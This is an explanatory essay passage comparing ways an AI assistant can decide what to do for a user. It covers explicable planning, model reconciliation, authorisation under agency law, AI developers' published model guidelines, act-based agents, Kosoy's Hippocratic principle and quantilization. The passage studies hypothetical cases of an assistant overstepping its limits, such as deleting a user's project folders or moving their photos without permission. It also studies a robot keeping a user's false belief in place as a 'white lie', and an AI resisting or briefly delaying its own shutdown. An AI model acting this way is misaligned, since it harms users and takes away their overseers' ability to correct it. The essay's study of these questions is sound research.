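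The main test used a robot building towers from blocks. Some blocks were heavy and took more effort to lift, but they looked the same as the light ones, so the robot's least-effort plan could look needlessly long. The researchers labelled plans for 23 problems and expanded them to about 15,000 examples by renaming the blocks. Thirteen people then watched videos of a least-effort plan and a more explicable plan for each of eight new problems. They could connect 97.3 per cent of the actions in the explicable plans with the task of building a tower, compared with 77.8 per cent in the least-effort plans. On a scale from 1 to 10 for comprehensibility, they gave the explicable plans an average of 9.65 and the least-effort plans 6.92.

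The researchers chose test problems in which the most efficient plan was likely to look strange, so the difference would probably be smaller across ordinary problems. At least in a simulation of the rover, plans were only modestly longer when the program also optimized for predictability, by between 0.4 and 11.6 per cent on average across six trials.

However, people can understand what an action is for without expecting it. Anyone can see that breaking the bulbs darkens the room, so a viewer could easily label it as part of that task. The user of the laptop could likewise see that deleting the project folders frees up space. These labels are better at detecting pointless behaviour than ruthless behaviour, so both actions could get the highest explicability score even though the robot and the assistant should avoid them.

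### Explicability, legibility and predictability

Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, later combined these ideas in one framework. In it, an observer has several hypotheses about the robot's model and revises them with Bayes' theorem as the robot acts. A further hypothesis, $M^0$, is that the robot's model is none of the ones the observer has thought of. Under $M^0$, every possible behaviour is equally likely.

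Three properties of behaviour correspond to three probabilities. In research on robot motion, *legibility* means that a movement reveals the robot's goal.

| Property | Probability that should be high, given the actions so far | In the laptop example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicability | That one of the observer's own hypotheses is right, $1 - P(M^0)$ | The user can make sense of what the assistant is doing |
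| Legibility | That the robot has the goal (or other feature) it really has | The user can tell that the assistant is freeing up space and not making a backup |
| Predictability | That the robot will continue as it in fact will | The user can tell which files the assistant will deal with next |

To apply this version of explicability to the laptop example, suppose the user's original four credences come from a single hypothesis about the assistant, and the user also gives a credence of 0.05 to $M^0$, which spreads its probability evenly over the four strategies. The user's credence in $M^0$ falls to 0.02 if the assistant clears the caches, stays at about 0.05 if it lists the large files, and rises to 0.21 if it moves the photos. If the assistant deletes the project folders, the credence rises to 0.57, so the user now thinks they have probably misunderstood the assistant.

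The result is also sensible for a user who has no idea which of a hundred strategies to expect. Each strategy has a probability of 0.01 under both the user's own hypothesis and $M^0$, so nothing the assistant does will change the user's credence in $M^0$.

The account still depends on how finely a modeller divides behaviour. If we again count 20 orders of clearing the caches as separate behaviours, there are 23 possible behaviours instead of four, and $M^0$ gives each a smaller probability. Deleting the folders now raises the credence in $M^0$ only to 0.19. The user's view of the deletion hasn't changed, but the deletion looks much more explicable because the modeller has listed more ways of clearing the caches.

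Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction*, tested an earlier version of the theory on people recruited online. They first tested whether the other routes available to a robot affect how surprising its choice is. Participants saw a robot take a roundabout route on two nearly identical maps, one of which had more routes close to the straight line they expected. Among the 22 who passed a comprehension check, average surprise was 8.2 out of 10 on the map with more of these routes and 7.6 on the other. The difference was small but statistically significant (p = 0.04), and a measure based only on distance from the expected plan would not capture it.

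Another experiment tested legibility, or how clearly a robot's movements show its goal. An office robot was going for either coffee or the mail and could never turn back. A strange detour would put the mail out of reach, so older definitions of legibility would count it as an excellent signal that the robot wanted coffee. The researchers told participants that the robot might have other tasks, and added a plant and a trash bin to the map. Of the 30 people who saw the detour, 27 concluded that the robot was after neither coffee nor mail, while 28 of the 31 who saw a more natural route correctly answered coffee. An assistant that acts oddly to signal its purpose will probably just make its user doubt that they understand it.

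The researchers also predicted that a plan would be equally explicable whether it fitted one hypothesis or several. Surprise ratings averaged 2.2 on a seven-point scale in one group and 1.9 in the other, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.4). The groups had only 32 and 31 people, so this is weak evidence that the two kinds of plan are equally explicable.

The Bayesian account shows that explicable plans are most useful when the user is wrong about the robot, since otherwise the robot could follow its own best plan. But acting as a mistaken user expects confirms the mistake. Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that one could regard such plans as white lies. They also describe a milder version, in which the robot considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to what the user expects. They call this lying by omission, because the robot leaves the false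 belief in place.

### Correcting the mental model

The alternative is to tell the user what they have wrong. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) define an explanation as a set of changes to the person's mental model that makes the AI system's plan optimal in the changed model. They call this process *model reconciliation*. Suppose the laptop user thinks that the caches are large and doesn't know about the duplicate music library. If the assistant tells them that the caches are small and that the library is duplicated, removing one copy becomes the obvious thing to do. Just announcing the removal would also make the user expect it, but would not show them why it made sense.

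Explaining takes time as well, so Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, let a program choose how much to explain and how much to conform. The plan must be optimal in the person's model once the person has heard the explanation. Among the plans and explanations that meet this condition, the program minimises

$$|E| + \lambda\,\big(c(\pi_R) - c^*\big)$$

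where $|E|$ is the number of corrections in the explanation, $c^*$ is the cost of the robot's cheapest plan, and $\lambda$ is the weight on each unit of extra cost. When $\lambda$ is zero, the robot explains as little as possible, however expensive the plan. When $\lambda$ is high, it follows its own best plan and explains whatever it has to.

They demonstrate this with a robot searching a damaged building, directed by a commander outside whose map is out of date. The commander expects the robot to use a passage that is now blocked. The robot can clear rubble from another passage and make one correction to the map, or go through a gap in a collapsed wall, which is quicker but requires three corrections. In this case, even the plan closest to the commander's expectations needs some explanation.

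In their study's version of this scenario, the robot's best plans cost 5.5 units on average and needed 2.5 corrections. Compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one correction, while fully explicable plans cost 16 and needed none. These averages come from different sets of problems, but for a single problem with these figures, conforming completely would be best only when $\lambda$ was below about 0.13. The compromise would be best from there up to 0.5, and the robot's own plan with a full explanation would be best above that. Explaining is therefore better than conforming when a few corrections save a lot of work, but conforming is better when communication is difficult, as it is for a rover on Mars, or when the detour is short.

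Explaining usually makes more sense when a task is repeated, because the robot may only have to explain once, whereas a robot that conforms to a user's mistaken belief has to take a detour every time. Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that a robot that has just received a software update could reveal a few of its new abilities at a time and otherwise carry on as before, so that it doesn't alarm the user.

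Kulkarni, Sreedharan and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Environments Conducive to Interpretable Robot Behavior*, add the option of changing the robot's surroundings. In their example, diners expect a robot waiter to pass between two tables, but it can only go around them. Two barriers on the floor would lead diners to expect the longer route, and the restaurant would pay for them only once. The researchers note that restrictions can go too far, since a robot locked in a cage is perfectly explicable but useless. They also assume that odd behaviour surprises people less each time they see it, so they give it less weight each time. That assumption would be risky for an assistant, because a user can get used to something and still object to it.

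People seem to understand explanations of this kind. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) asked students to play the robot and justify its route to a teammate with an outdated map. Most of the 12 who were not told to be brief listed every difference between the maps. Among 10 others who were told to use as little information as possible, most gave only the corrections that made the route optimal on the teammate's map.

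In a second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's plans were the best available. Those who asked for an explanation mostly judged correctly. Participants asked less often when the plan was already optimal on their own map, but still did so about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution. A correct answer added 50 points, a wrong one subtracted 20 and an explanation subtracted 5, so asking was worthwhile if it would raise the chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points. They also point out that people aren't perfect planners, so a user may not notice that a plan is the best one on their own map. This is a problem for any method that assumes users expect the optimal plan.

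The formula for balancing the two also leaves out how hard the explanation is for the user to follow, although it counts the explanation's length and the robot's extra work. Even explanations of equal length can differ, since *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value theoretically equivalent corrections differently.

Model reconciliation also assumes that the user's model, rather than the plan, needs to change. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead lets the user ask why the plan doesn't do something else, and uses the question to add a constraint to the planning problem. If the laptop user asks "Why not leave my photos where they are?", the planner can look for a plan that leaves them there. The user may have understood the first plan and just want a different one.

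### Where the mental model comes from

All of these calculations need $M_H$, and much of the research takes it as given. Chakraborti and colleagues' work on balancing assumes that the program knows the mental model and that the person can plan as well as the program can. Kulkarni and colleagues treat the model as an input, arguing that developers usually have a generic picture of their users. Taking the model as given is reasonable in a factory or a restaurant, where everyone has seen the same few tasks many times, but much less so for a general-purpose assistant, whose users differ widely in what they know about computers and may ask for almost anything.

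A generic model leaves out the differences between users' expectations. The questionnaire for the car recorded the majority view of 20 drivers, so a driver who disagreed would get a car that behaved as other people expected.

Zhang and colleagues give the most complete reply to this objection by learning the labels directly, so their program never needs to represent the mental model. But people must label many plans in the same domain, and someone must supply the list of tasks that the labels refer to. Zhang and colleagues tested the program on one kind of rover and one kind of tower. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024), a book that collects the group's work, has a chapter on acquiring mental models. It covers planning under uncertainty about the user's model, explaining without an explicit model, and starting from prototypical users. Inferring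 someone's beliefs from their behaviour raises a deeper difficulty, since different combinations of beliefs and aims can produce the same behaviour.

Even when the user's mental model is known, the computation can be slow. The balancing program searches through possible versions of that model and has to solve a new planning problem for each. On six test problems, it took less than a minute when the two models differed in two respects, and between 53 seconds and 93 minutes when they differed in ten.

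Research on these methods continues. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) treats explanation and expected behaviour as complementary ways to keep a user's expectations in line with a robot's model. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) restates model reconciliation and the use of a learned distance to guide the search, and *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) addresses legibility. All three belong to the classical planning tradition, in which a modeller writes out the available actions and their effects in advance.

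Assistants that run on language models usually have no such list. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) proposes that agents learn "mental world models" of their users' goals and beliefs, but notes that several studies have found language models limited at reasoning about what others think. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) makes the proposal closest to explicable planning. A language model would suggest interpretations of what the user believes and wants, and a separate, explicit record would store them with the evidence and the remaining uncertainty. The agent could then consult the record when considering how the user will interpret its actions.

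This is a design, not an experiment, and the same paper warns that guarantees proved for a particular model may fail when an agent misreads an instruction, lacks information or uses a tool with unexpected effects. The design would at least let a user or developer inspect what the assistant thought the user expected. If the record wrongly showed that the user regarded the project folders as disposable, every distance calculated from it would also be wrong, but someone could find and correct the entry.

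## The case for authorisation and approval

The threshold rule and explicable planning both start from what the user predicts, but people can predict things they never allowed. Someone who hires a house-sitter may be fairly sure that the sitter will drink the good wine, and can still complain when he does, because nobody said he could. On the authorisation view, an assistant likewise may do only what its user has permitted.

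Permission can be actual or hypothetical. A user actually permits something by saying so or by giving an instruction that implies it. A user hypothetically approves of something if they would say yes when asked. An assistant can have one without the other. Suppose that a year ago the laptop user told the assistant to delete anything they hadn't opened for two years, and has since forgotten. The assistant now has permission to delete the old project folders, but if it asked, the user would be horrified and say no.

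### What the user has permitted

An assistant's *scope of authority* is the set of actions that its user has permitted, expressly or by implication. The request "Free up space on my laptop" expressly permits almost no specific action, but it implies permission to clear the caches, since the assistant has to remove something and hardly anyone wants to keep a cache. It is less clear whether the request also permits emptying the trash.

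A user's instruction can easily seem to permit more than it does. Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot* advises people who use "dots", OpenAI's assistants that keep working between conversations and can make purchases with the user's approval. It recommends spelling out in advance that a $100 budget for a coffee maker limits what the dot may spend but doesn't permit it to buy one, and that approving one email doesn't permit it to send the next.

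OpenAI has its own rules on this in the Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. It published the latest version on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that models now need judgment for situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from OpenAI's Model Spec in which a user needs a business trip to London booked. Before booking anything, the model has to propose a scope, with a budget of at most $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the job. It must then never exceed those limits, even when doing so would serve the user's interests. If a flight that brought the total to $4,150 would spare the user a night in an airport, the model would have to ask before booking it. It also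 couldn't get another program to book the flight. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) highlights, among other additions, a note that the model shouldn't get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.

A strict scope also helps when a well-meaning assistant misunderstands. The October 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) lists staying within bounds and controlling side effects among the ways to reduce the impact of a model's errors. A side effect is a change the task didn't call for, such as the loss of a project folder when the user only wanted more space.

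The new version gives clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals when controlling side effects, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). It also makes control of side effects a "user-level" principle, so a user can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, since the principle used to belong to the highest level. But the change fits the authorisation view rather well. If the user's permission is what makes a side effect acceptable, the user should be able to give it. The highest level still includes a related rule that the model should treat side effects as real, even when the task looks like a test or a simulation, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise.

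No user can specify everything, so the model also needs rules for filling gaps. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world. Infobae reports that when someone is comparing job offers, the model may rely on a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows them the assumption and lets them correct it.

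Whether the model should check with a user before acting depends on the purpose of the user's earlier instructions. In an example that Clubic reports, a user has told the model to stop them ordering sweets on impulse. When they later ask for a chocolate fondant, the model asks once whether they want to make an exception, and orders it if they do. When they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask, because the instruction wasn't meant to cover sweets for other people.

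OpenAI also limits how a model may act on its predictions about the user. A model can point out that the user may regret an angry email. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a model which predicts a user's decision mustn't act as if the user had already made it. So a model's confidence that the user would agree doesn't give it permission to act. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that all of this is what OpenAI is aiming for, and that the company says its current models don't yet fully reflect it.

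### The comparison with human agents

The law of agency already has an account of implied permission, because people have always had to act for others on incomplete instructions. In this area of law, an *agent* acts on behalf of a *principal*. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), which sets out American law on the subject as rules, an agent has *actual authority* for an act if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it. Actual authority also covers steps necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them.

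A technician hired to free up space on a client's computer could reasonably infer that the client wants the caches deleted. They couldn't reasonably infer the same about the project folders, at least while there was plenty of other material to remove. If the client already pays for cloud storage and moved last year's photos there, they may want this year's moved too. If the client has never used cloud storage, the technician should ask before moving the photos.

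This test doesn't depend directly on what the principal predicts. A client who expects a broker to pad the bill hasn't authorised the padding. Predictions can still matter indirectly, because a principal who knows what an agent keeps doing and doesn't object may give the agent good reason to believe that it's welcome. Suppose two users' assistants have each emptied the trash three times without asking, and both users are equally sure that it will happen again. The user who noticed each time and said nothing may by now have authorised a fourth time, but the user who complained each time hasn't.

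Agency law also treats approval after the fact separately. A principal can *ratify* an unauthorised act, which then counts as though the agent had had authority all along. But only the principal can ratify it, and an agent's guess that they would is not enough.

A practical advantage of this test is that a third party can apply it without knowing the user's degrees of belief, which nobody records. What the user typed, which settings they chose and what they objected to are often on record, and a third party can judge what a reasonable agent would have concluded from them.

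The comparison with human agents is only an analogy. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. Unlike a program, a human agent who exceeds their authority may also have to pay for the damage, which gives them a reason to be careful.

### What the user would approve

Actual permission gives an assistant little guidance about things its user never mentioned. The hypothetical version of the view still applies in those cases, because one can always consider what the user would say if asked.

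In Arbital's *Act based agents*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls AI systems *act-based* if they focus on their users' short-term preferences about what to do. Such an agent could choose actions that the user would approve of, that the user would take, or that serve what the user currently wants as a means to their goals. It doesn't work out what would be best for the user in the long run and then pursue that.

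Christiano argues that this makes mistakes less dangerous. You need only the vaguest understanding of people to guess that killing the user is something they wouldn't approve of, wouldn't do and don't want. An agent with a somewhat wrong picture of its user would still get that right. It would also know that the user wants it to ask questions and not manipulate them, and by asking it would gradually correct its picture. He compares the right behaviour to a point surrounded by a huge crater of "good enough" behaviours, where the developer only has to land somewhere in the crater.

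Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, applies this to agents that help people correct them. An agent that chooses by approval relies on predicted answers to the question "how happy would you be if I did *a*?" It turns off when the user presses the off button because that is what the user wants at that moment. By contrast, an assistant that has concluded that its user's long-term interest lies in a tidy disk has a reason to resist if the user tries to restore deleted files, because that makes the disk less tidy. Christiano warns that a slight divergence in long-term values could turn such an agent and its user into adversaries.

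The argument works only if objections are easy to predict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, has suggested that this only seems easy to humans. Christiano replies that an agent considering a deceptive plan has already done the harder work of devising it, and that judging from a description of the plan whether it would mislead someone is relatively simple. He adds that smarter agents should be better at such predictions, and that developers will see a lot of evidence about this long before the agents become very powerful.

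This argument is convincing for the worst acts but much less so for ordinary ones. Suppose the laptop user, if asked, would rate clearing the caches at +60, moving the photos at −10 and deleting the project folders at −90, on a scale from −100 to +100. An assistant whose estimates are off by up to 30 points will never think the user approves of the deletion, because its highest possible estimate is −60. But its estimate for moving the photos could be anywhere from −40 to +20, so it may well move them against the user's wishes.

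If an assistant considers enough strategies, it can wrongly conclude that the user would approve of even the worst ones. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 points, and it looks at 10,000 strategies that the user would rate at −90. If the errors are independent, it will, on average, overrate 13 or 14 of them by more than 90 points and conclude that the user would approve. If it then picks the strategy that frees the most space from those it thinks the user would approve, it may pick one of these.

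A reader commenting on *Corrigibility* proposes addressing this kind of problem with a pessimistic estimate, made more pessimistic the more options the agent has searched. In the example, subtracting 45 points from every estimate leaves only about a 1 in 30 chance that any of the 10,000 passes. But nearly a third of the time, the assistant would then also ask needlessly before clearing the caches. Christiano says his argument mostly concerns situations like those the agent met in training. He thinks the most plausible way to make the predictions themselves reliable is adversarial training, in which developers look for cases the system gets wrong and train it on them.

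Christiano also names a drawback of all act-based agents, which is that they have only as much foresight as their users. If people can't understand how an action would help them, the agent won't take it. In *Act based agents*, he hopes that users can keep up by using other AI systems to help them evaluate a proposal, handing the decision to people they trust, or spending a few days on a choice that the AI made in seconds. That may suit a large decision, but it would be excessive for a small task such as clearing a disk.

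### What Claude's principals would prohibit

Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the character and conduct the company wants its AI model to have. In the January 2026 edition, *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks Claude not to take high-stakes autonomous actions that its principals have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. Its principals are Anthropic, the operators who build products on Anthropic's models, and the end users.

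Under this provision, Claude's belief that a user would say no if asked is a reason to hold back, but a belief that the user would say yes doesn't count as permission. This fits with OpenAI's rule about predicted decisions. There is good reason to treat the two beliefs differently, since an assistant that wrongly predicts a yes may delete the folders against the user's wishes, while one that wrongly predicts a no only misses an opportunity or asks an unnecessary question.

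The "high-stakes" condition also covers the severity of the outcome, which a threshold on credences leaves out. Deleting the project folders is plausibly high-stakes, and nearly any user would prohibit it. Moving the photos probably isn't high-stakes if the user can move them back, so this provision would leave it to other rules. A user who would be indifferent to the move also wouldn't prohibit it if asked, though they wouldn't approve of it enthusiastically.

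### Where prediction and approval come apart

The main argument for the authorisation view comes from cases in which what the user expects differs from what the user would approve.

| | The user would approve | The user would not approve |
|---|---|---|
| **The user expects it** | Clearing the caches | Emptying the trash without asking, after doing so three times despite complaints |
| **The user does not expect it** | Removing one of two copies of the music library | Deleting the old project folders |

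Both criteria let the assistant clear the caches but not delete the project folders. Testing an assistant only on cases like these would not reveal which one it follows.

The user is nearly certain that the assistant will empty the trash, so a rule based on what the user expects allows it, while a rule based on approval does not. Approval gives the better result here, because the expectation criterion makes the fourth time more acceptable than the first only because the assistant has already ignored the user three times. Gabriel and colleagues could answer that an assistant should follow norms, and that these should change as users form preferences about what it does. That would solve the problem, but only because the assistant would then be responding to what the user wants as well as what the user predicts.

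The criteria also disagree about the music library. The expectation criterion requires a check-in, but if hypothetical approval is enough, the assistant can remove the copy without asking. Requiring actual permission is stricter here than requiring hypothetical approval. A reasonable agent might think that "free up space" covers an exact duplicate, but it might instead suspect that the second copy is a deliberate backup, and then it would have to ask.

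The two disagreements aren't equally serious. Asking about the music takes the user a few seconds, while emptying the trash may lose them a file. A supporter of approval should therefore rely mainly on the trash case. If the criteria disagreed only in cases like the music library, the expectation view's only fault would be that it makes the assistant ask a few unnecessary questions.

### The reply from the expectation view

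A defender of expectations can first point out that permissions are never complete. In another of OpenAI's examples, which Clubic reports, a user has authorised the model to pay a supplier's recurring bills without asking if they are under $5,000. One month the supplier's bank details change. The bill is still under $5,000 and the permission contains nothing about bank details, but the model has to stop, because fraudsters who pose as suppliers often begin by changing the account number.

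The limit the user stated can't explain why the model should stop. The natural explanation is that the user gave permission assuming the usual bill would go to the usual account, and this payment would go to a new one. So the authorisation view seems to depend on the user's expectations to determine how far a permission extends. These expectations differ somewhat from the ones Gabriel and colleagues have in mind, because the user may be quite certain that the assistant will pay whatever bill arrives and still not have foreseen the new account number.

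Broad permissions have the same weakness. In another example from Clubic, a user tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. Taken literally, "by any means" covers the lie, and a sufficiently annoyed user might even approve of it. Honesty towards the airline rules out the lie, and neither permission nor approval guarantees that honesty.

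Hypothetical approval avoids the problem of incomplete permissions, but an assistant has to guess at it, just as it has to guess at credences. It also has to decide which question to imagine asking the user. Christiano raises a version of this problem with a chess move. A player can have preferences about the move itself, about keeping a bishop, about winning the game and about what winning will do for their life, and he says the important differences between these are unclear. The laptop user might likewise say no to "Shall I move your photos?" and yes to "Shall I make room for the update you've been trying to install?", even though the assistant would do the same thing in either case.

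A user's approval is sometimes easier to guess than their expectations. Someone who has never met the user can be confident that the user would object to losing their work, but can't easily tell what the user thinks a particular program is about to do. But when a user has watched an assistant do the same thing fifty times, their expectation is fairly predictable, while their approval of an unusual step may depend on facts the assistant has never seen.

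The most important reply is that people can plan only around what they can predict. Suppose a user has told the assistant that it may move or compress any large file. The user is about to fly with their grandmother and wants to show her some old photos on the plane, where there is no internet connection. The night before, the assistant moves the photos to cloud storage. It had permission, and if it had asked a week earlier, the user would have said yes. But the user didn't save a copy, because they couldn't tell from such a broad permission that the assistant would move those photos that night.

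An act-based agent could take this into account, because people also have preferences about being told things. Among the first things Christiano lists wanting from AI systems is help staying informed about their behaviour and avoiding unpleasant surprises. If the user would want a warning before the photos are moved, they wouldn't approve of the assistant moving them without one. But the assistant then has to work out when a surprise would matter, and it may not know about the flight. A rule that requires the assistant to check in before any improbable strategy doesn't depend on that knowledge, though the assistant will also ask when there is no flight.

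## The case for doing no harm by the user's own beliefs

The user with the flight had no belief about whether the assistant would move the photos that night, but they could have said at once that the move would leave them worse off. People often have firmer beliefs about outcomes than about software. On the fourth view, the user's beliefs about outcomes should limit what an assistant does. It may surprise the user, as long as it does no harm by the user's own beliefs.

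### The Hippocratic principle

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI safety, proposed the *Hippocratic principle* in 2021. Under this principle, an AI system should not make things worse, on average, than if the user handled them alone, where the average weights each possible outcome by the probability the user gives it. Kosoy motivates the principle with a choice between running a Hippocratic AI you already have and continuing to think about other designs. If the AI follows the principle, running it is at least as good as continuing to think, as far as you can tell.

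Her formal version is slightly stricter than a plain average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\upsilon\sim\zeta}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}[V_\upsilon(T)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}[V_\upsilon(T)]\big)_+\Big]\le\epsilon$$

Here $\upsilon$ is one possible description of the world and the user, $\zeta$ gives the AI's credence in each description, $V_\upsilon(T)$ is the value of the result as the user sees it, and $T$ is the time at which the result is evaluated. The small plus sign means the formula counts any shortfall but treats gains as zero. The inequality must hold for every $T$.

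Suppose the laptop assistant has a credence of 0.9 that the user has a backup of the old project folders and 0.1 that there is none. Deleting the folders leaves the user 3 units better off if there is a backup and 20 units worse off if there isn't. On average, deletion gains 0.7 units. But the formula counts only the expected shortfall, 0.1 × 20 = 2 units, without offsetting it by the possible gain, so the deletion fails unless $\epsilon$ is at least 2.

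The principle also protects the user who feared losing the project folders. The threshold rule allowed the deletion because that fear led the user to expect it. But the user also believes losing the folders would be terrible, so the deletion fails the Hippocratic test however strongly they expect it.

This standard is harder to apply when the assistant knows more than the user. Chess programs beat people partly by making moves that most people would consider bad, so a user who evaluated each move might think the program was ruining the game. Kosoy answers that a user can trust a move without understanding it if they know it came from an exhaustive search. Similarly, a user who believes they have only one copy of their music library would regard the removal of the duplicate as a loss, but would change their mind on learning that the assistant had compared the files and found them identical.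 The beliefs that count must therefore include what the user would conclude from the assistant's evidence, and the assistant has to work that out too.

The baseline also holds the assistant to a low standard when the user is careless. If the user would otherwise have downloaded a dubious "cleaner" program that wipes half the disk, an assistant could wipe a third of it and still leave them better off. Some objections also have little to do with outcomes. An assistant that read the user's diary while looking for large files might leave everything as it was, but most users would say it should not have read the diary. The authorisation view explains that complaint much more easily.

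### Dangerousness

Kosoy had earlier defined a measure of *dangerousness*, which compares two ways of getting to some future event $S$ that the AI can observe. In one, the AI follows a baseline policy, such as leaving matters to the user, until $S$ happens. In the other, it follows its own learned policy until $S$ happens. In both cases, it then switches to whatever policy is best by the user's beliefs. Its dangerousness is the difference in expected utility, where utility is a number for how good the result is:

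$$D_S = \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{baseline until } S,\text{ then optimal}] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{AI until } S,\text{ then optimal}]$$

A positive number means the AI has done damage that even perfect conduct after $S$ can't repair. Zero or less means it has done no worse than the baseline.

Without $S$, the measure would miss some permanent losses. Suppose the laptop holds thousands of unsorted scans of family letters. The user will never read them, but a better assistant that could transcribe and index them all might arrive next year. Let $S$ be its arrival. If the present assistant does nothing until then, the expected utility is 10. If it deletes the scans, even the best use of the new assistant yields only 8. The dangerousness is 10 − 8 = 2, so the deletion fails. If it clears the caches instead and the expected utility is 11, the dangerousness is 10 − 11 = −1, so clearing them passes.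 A measure based only on the present assistant's performance would count the deletion as harmless, even though it prevents the new assistant from indexing the scans.

Kosoy meant this as a fallback, because her other guarantees require an AI that can represent the user's beliefs accurately. She worried about an AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe but not powerful enough to know that it shouldn't. Such an AI could still keep its dangerousness low by following the baseline, but it would have to learn something about the user's beliefs to do more than that.

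She illustrates the measure with an attempt to shut the AI down. The AI could comply, resist defensively by preventing the shutdown without damaging anything irreversibly, or resist offensively, for instance by doing something irreversible to the user so that they stop trying. The baseline is to comply, and the user's stated beliefs favour the shutdown. Offensive resistance scores badly because it permanently destroys value. Defensive resistance loses a little value for as long as it lasts. An AI with low dangerousness would therefore resist defensively for a short time at most and then comply.

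How long the AI could delay switching off depends on how much harm the user believes the delay does and how much dangerousness the designers tolerate. If the user believes that each hour of delay does 0.2 units of harm, and the designers tolerate a dangerousness of up to 0.1, the AI could delay for half an hour. That may be acceptable for a program tidying a disk, but it would be alarming in one that was sending payments. An act-based agent would switch off immediately if it correctly predicted that the user wanted it to.

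Byrnes, in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, is suspicious of arguments like this, which infer good behaviour at shutdown from a proof that the AI scores well on its objective. He thinks it is very hard to make a capable AI accept correction, and feels that the hard part has been "swept under the rug". Kosoy replies that cryptographers also prove a protocol secure against every possible attack without listing the attacks, and that this takes a lot of work and still leaves assumptions nobody can prove. Byrnes worries more specifically that an AI that predicts consequences better than people do may have to plan its own thinking. It could then acquire aims its designers didn't intend, and a proof would have to deal with those aims directly. The comparison with cryptography answers the objection that the argument is too easy, but it doesn't show that anyone can prove the required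 result for an AI of that kind.

### Quantilization

The safest way to build an assistant that meets the standard is to have it hand every decision back to the user, but that makes it useless. Kosoy's proposal relies on *quantilization*, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) introduced in 2015. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, each weighted by its likelihood. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the best fraction, and picks at random from that fraction.

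Suppose the laptop user, working alone, would choose each way of freeing up space with the probability in the table's second column. The assistant ranks the actions by how many gigabytes they recover, with deleting the project folders first and clearing the caches last, and keeps the top 10 per cent of the probability. This includes the full probabilities of deleting the folders (0.001) and moving the photos (0.049), plus 0.05 from reviewing large files, for a total of 0.10. Dividing each of these amounts by 0.10 gives the quantilizer's probabilities.

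| Action | User alone | Quantilizer, best 10 per cent | Program that maximises gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear caches and trash | 0.700 | 0 | 0 |
| Review large files | 0.250 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Move old photos to cloud storage | 0.049 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Delete old project folders | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |

The score is as crude as before, but the assistant now deletes the folders once in a hundred times rather than every time. The general rule follows from the same division. If the quantilizer keeps the best fraction $\varphi$, no action can become more than $1/\varphi$ times as likely as it was for the user. So if the user's own policy leads to disaster with probability $\varepsilon$,

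$$P(\text{disaster}) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\varphi}$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 0.000001 and $\varphi$ = 0.01, the risk is at most 0.0001, and it is that high only if every disastrous action looks good enough to fall within the top 1 per cent. Taylor proves the corresponding result for costs in general. Relying on a quantilizer that samples from the top 10 per cent has an expected cost at most 10 times that of relying on the original distribution, and for the top 1 per cent the limit is 100 times.

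This guarantee doesn't require anyone to know which actions are disastrous. *When to use quantilization* explains why choosing at random matters. If every action has a hidden loss that the score leaves out, and all anyone knows is that these losses are small on average when the person acts, an assistant that always chooses a single action may choose one with an enormous hidden loss. Subtracting a penalty for unusual actions doesn't remove this risk, because the assistant still chooses a single action. Explicable planning works this way, so its penalty for departing from the expected plan offers no comparable guarantee against hidden losses.

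The table also shows how quantilization differs from avoiding surprise. A quantilizer's base distribution describes what the user would do, not what the user expects the assistant to do. The quantilizer moves the photos about half the time, so a user whose credence in that was 0.05 would often be surprised.

Kosoy's method applies quantilization to short stretches of work. In Byrnes's account, the user and the AI share one keyboard, and at each step the AI either types or hands over to the user. The user regularly reports how likely they are to succeed or fail within the next hour, day or month if they carry on alone. By watching, the AI learns what the user tends to do and which actions make the user more hopeful later.

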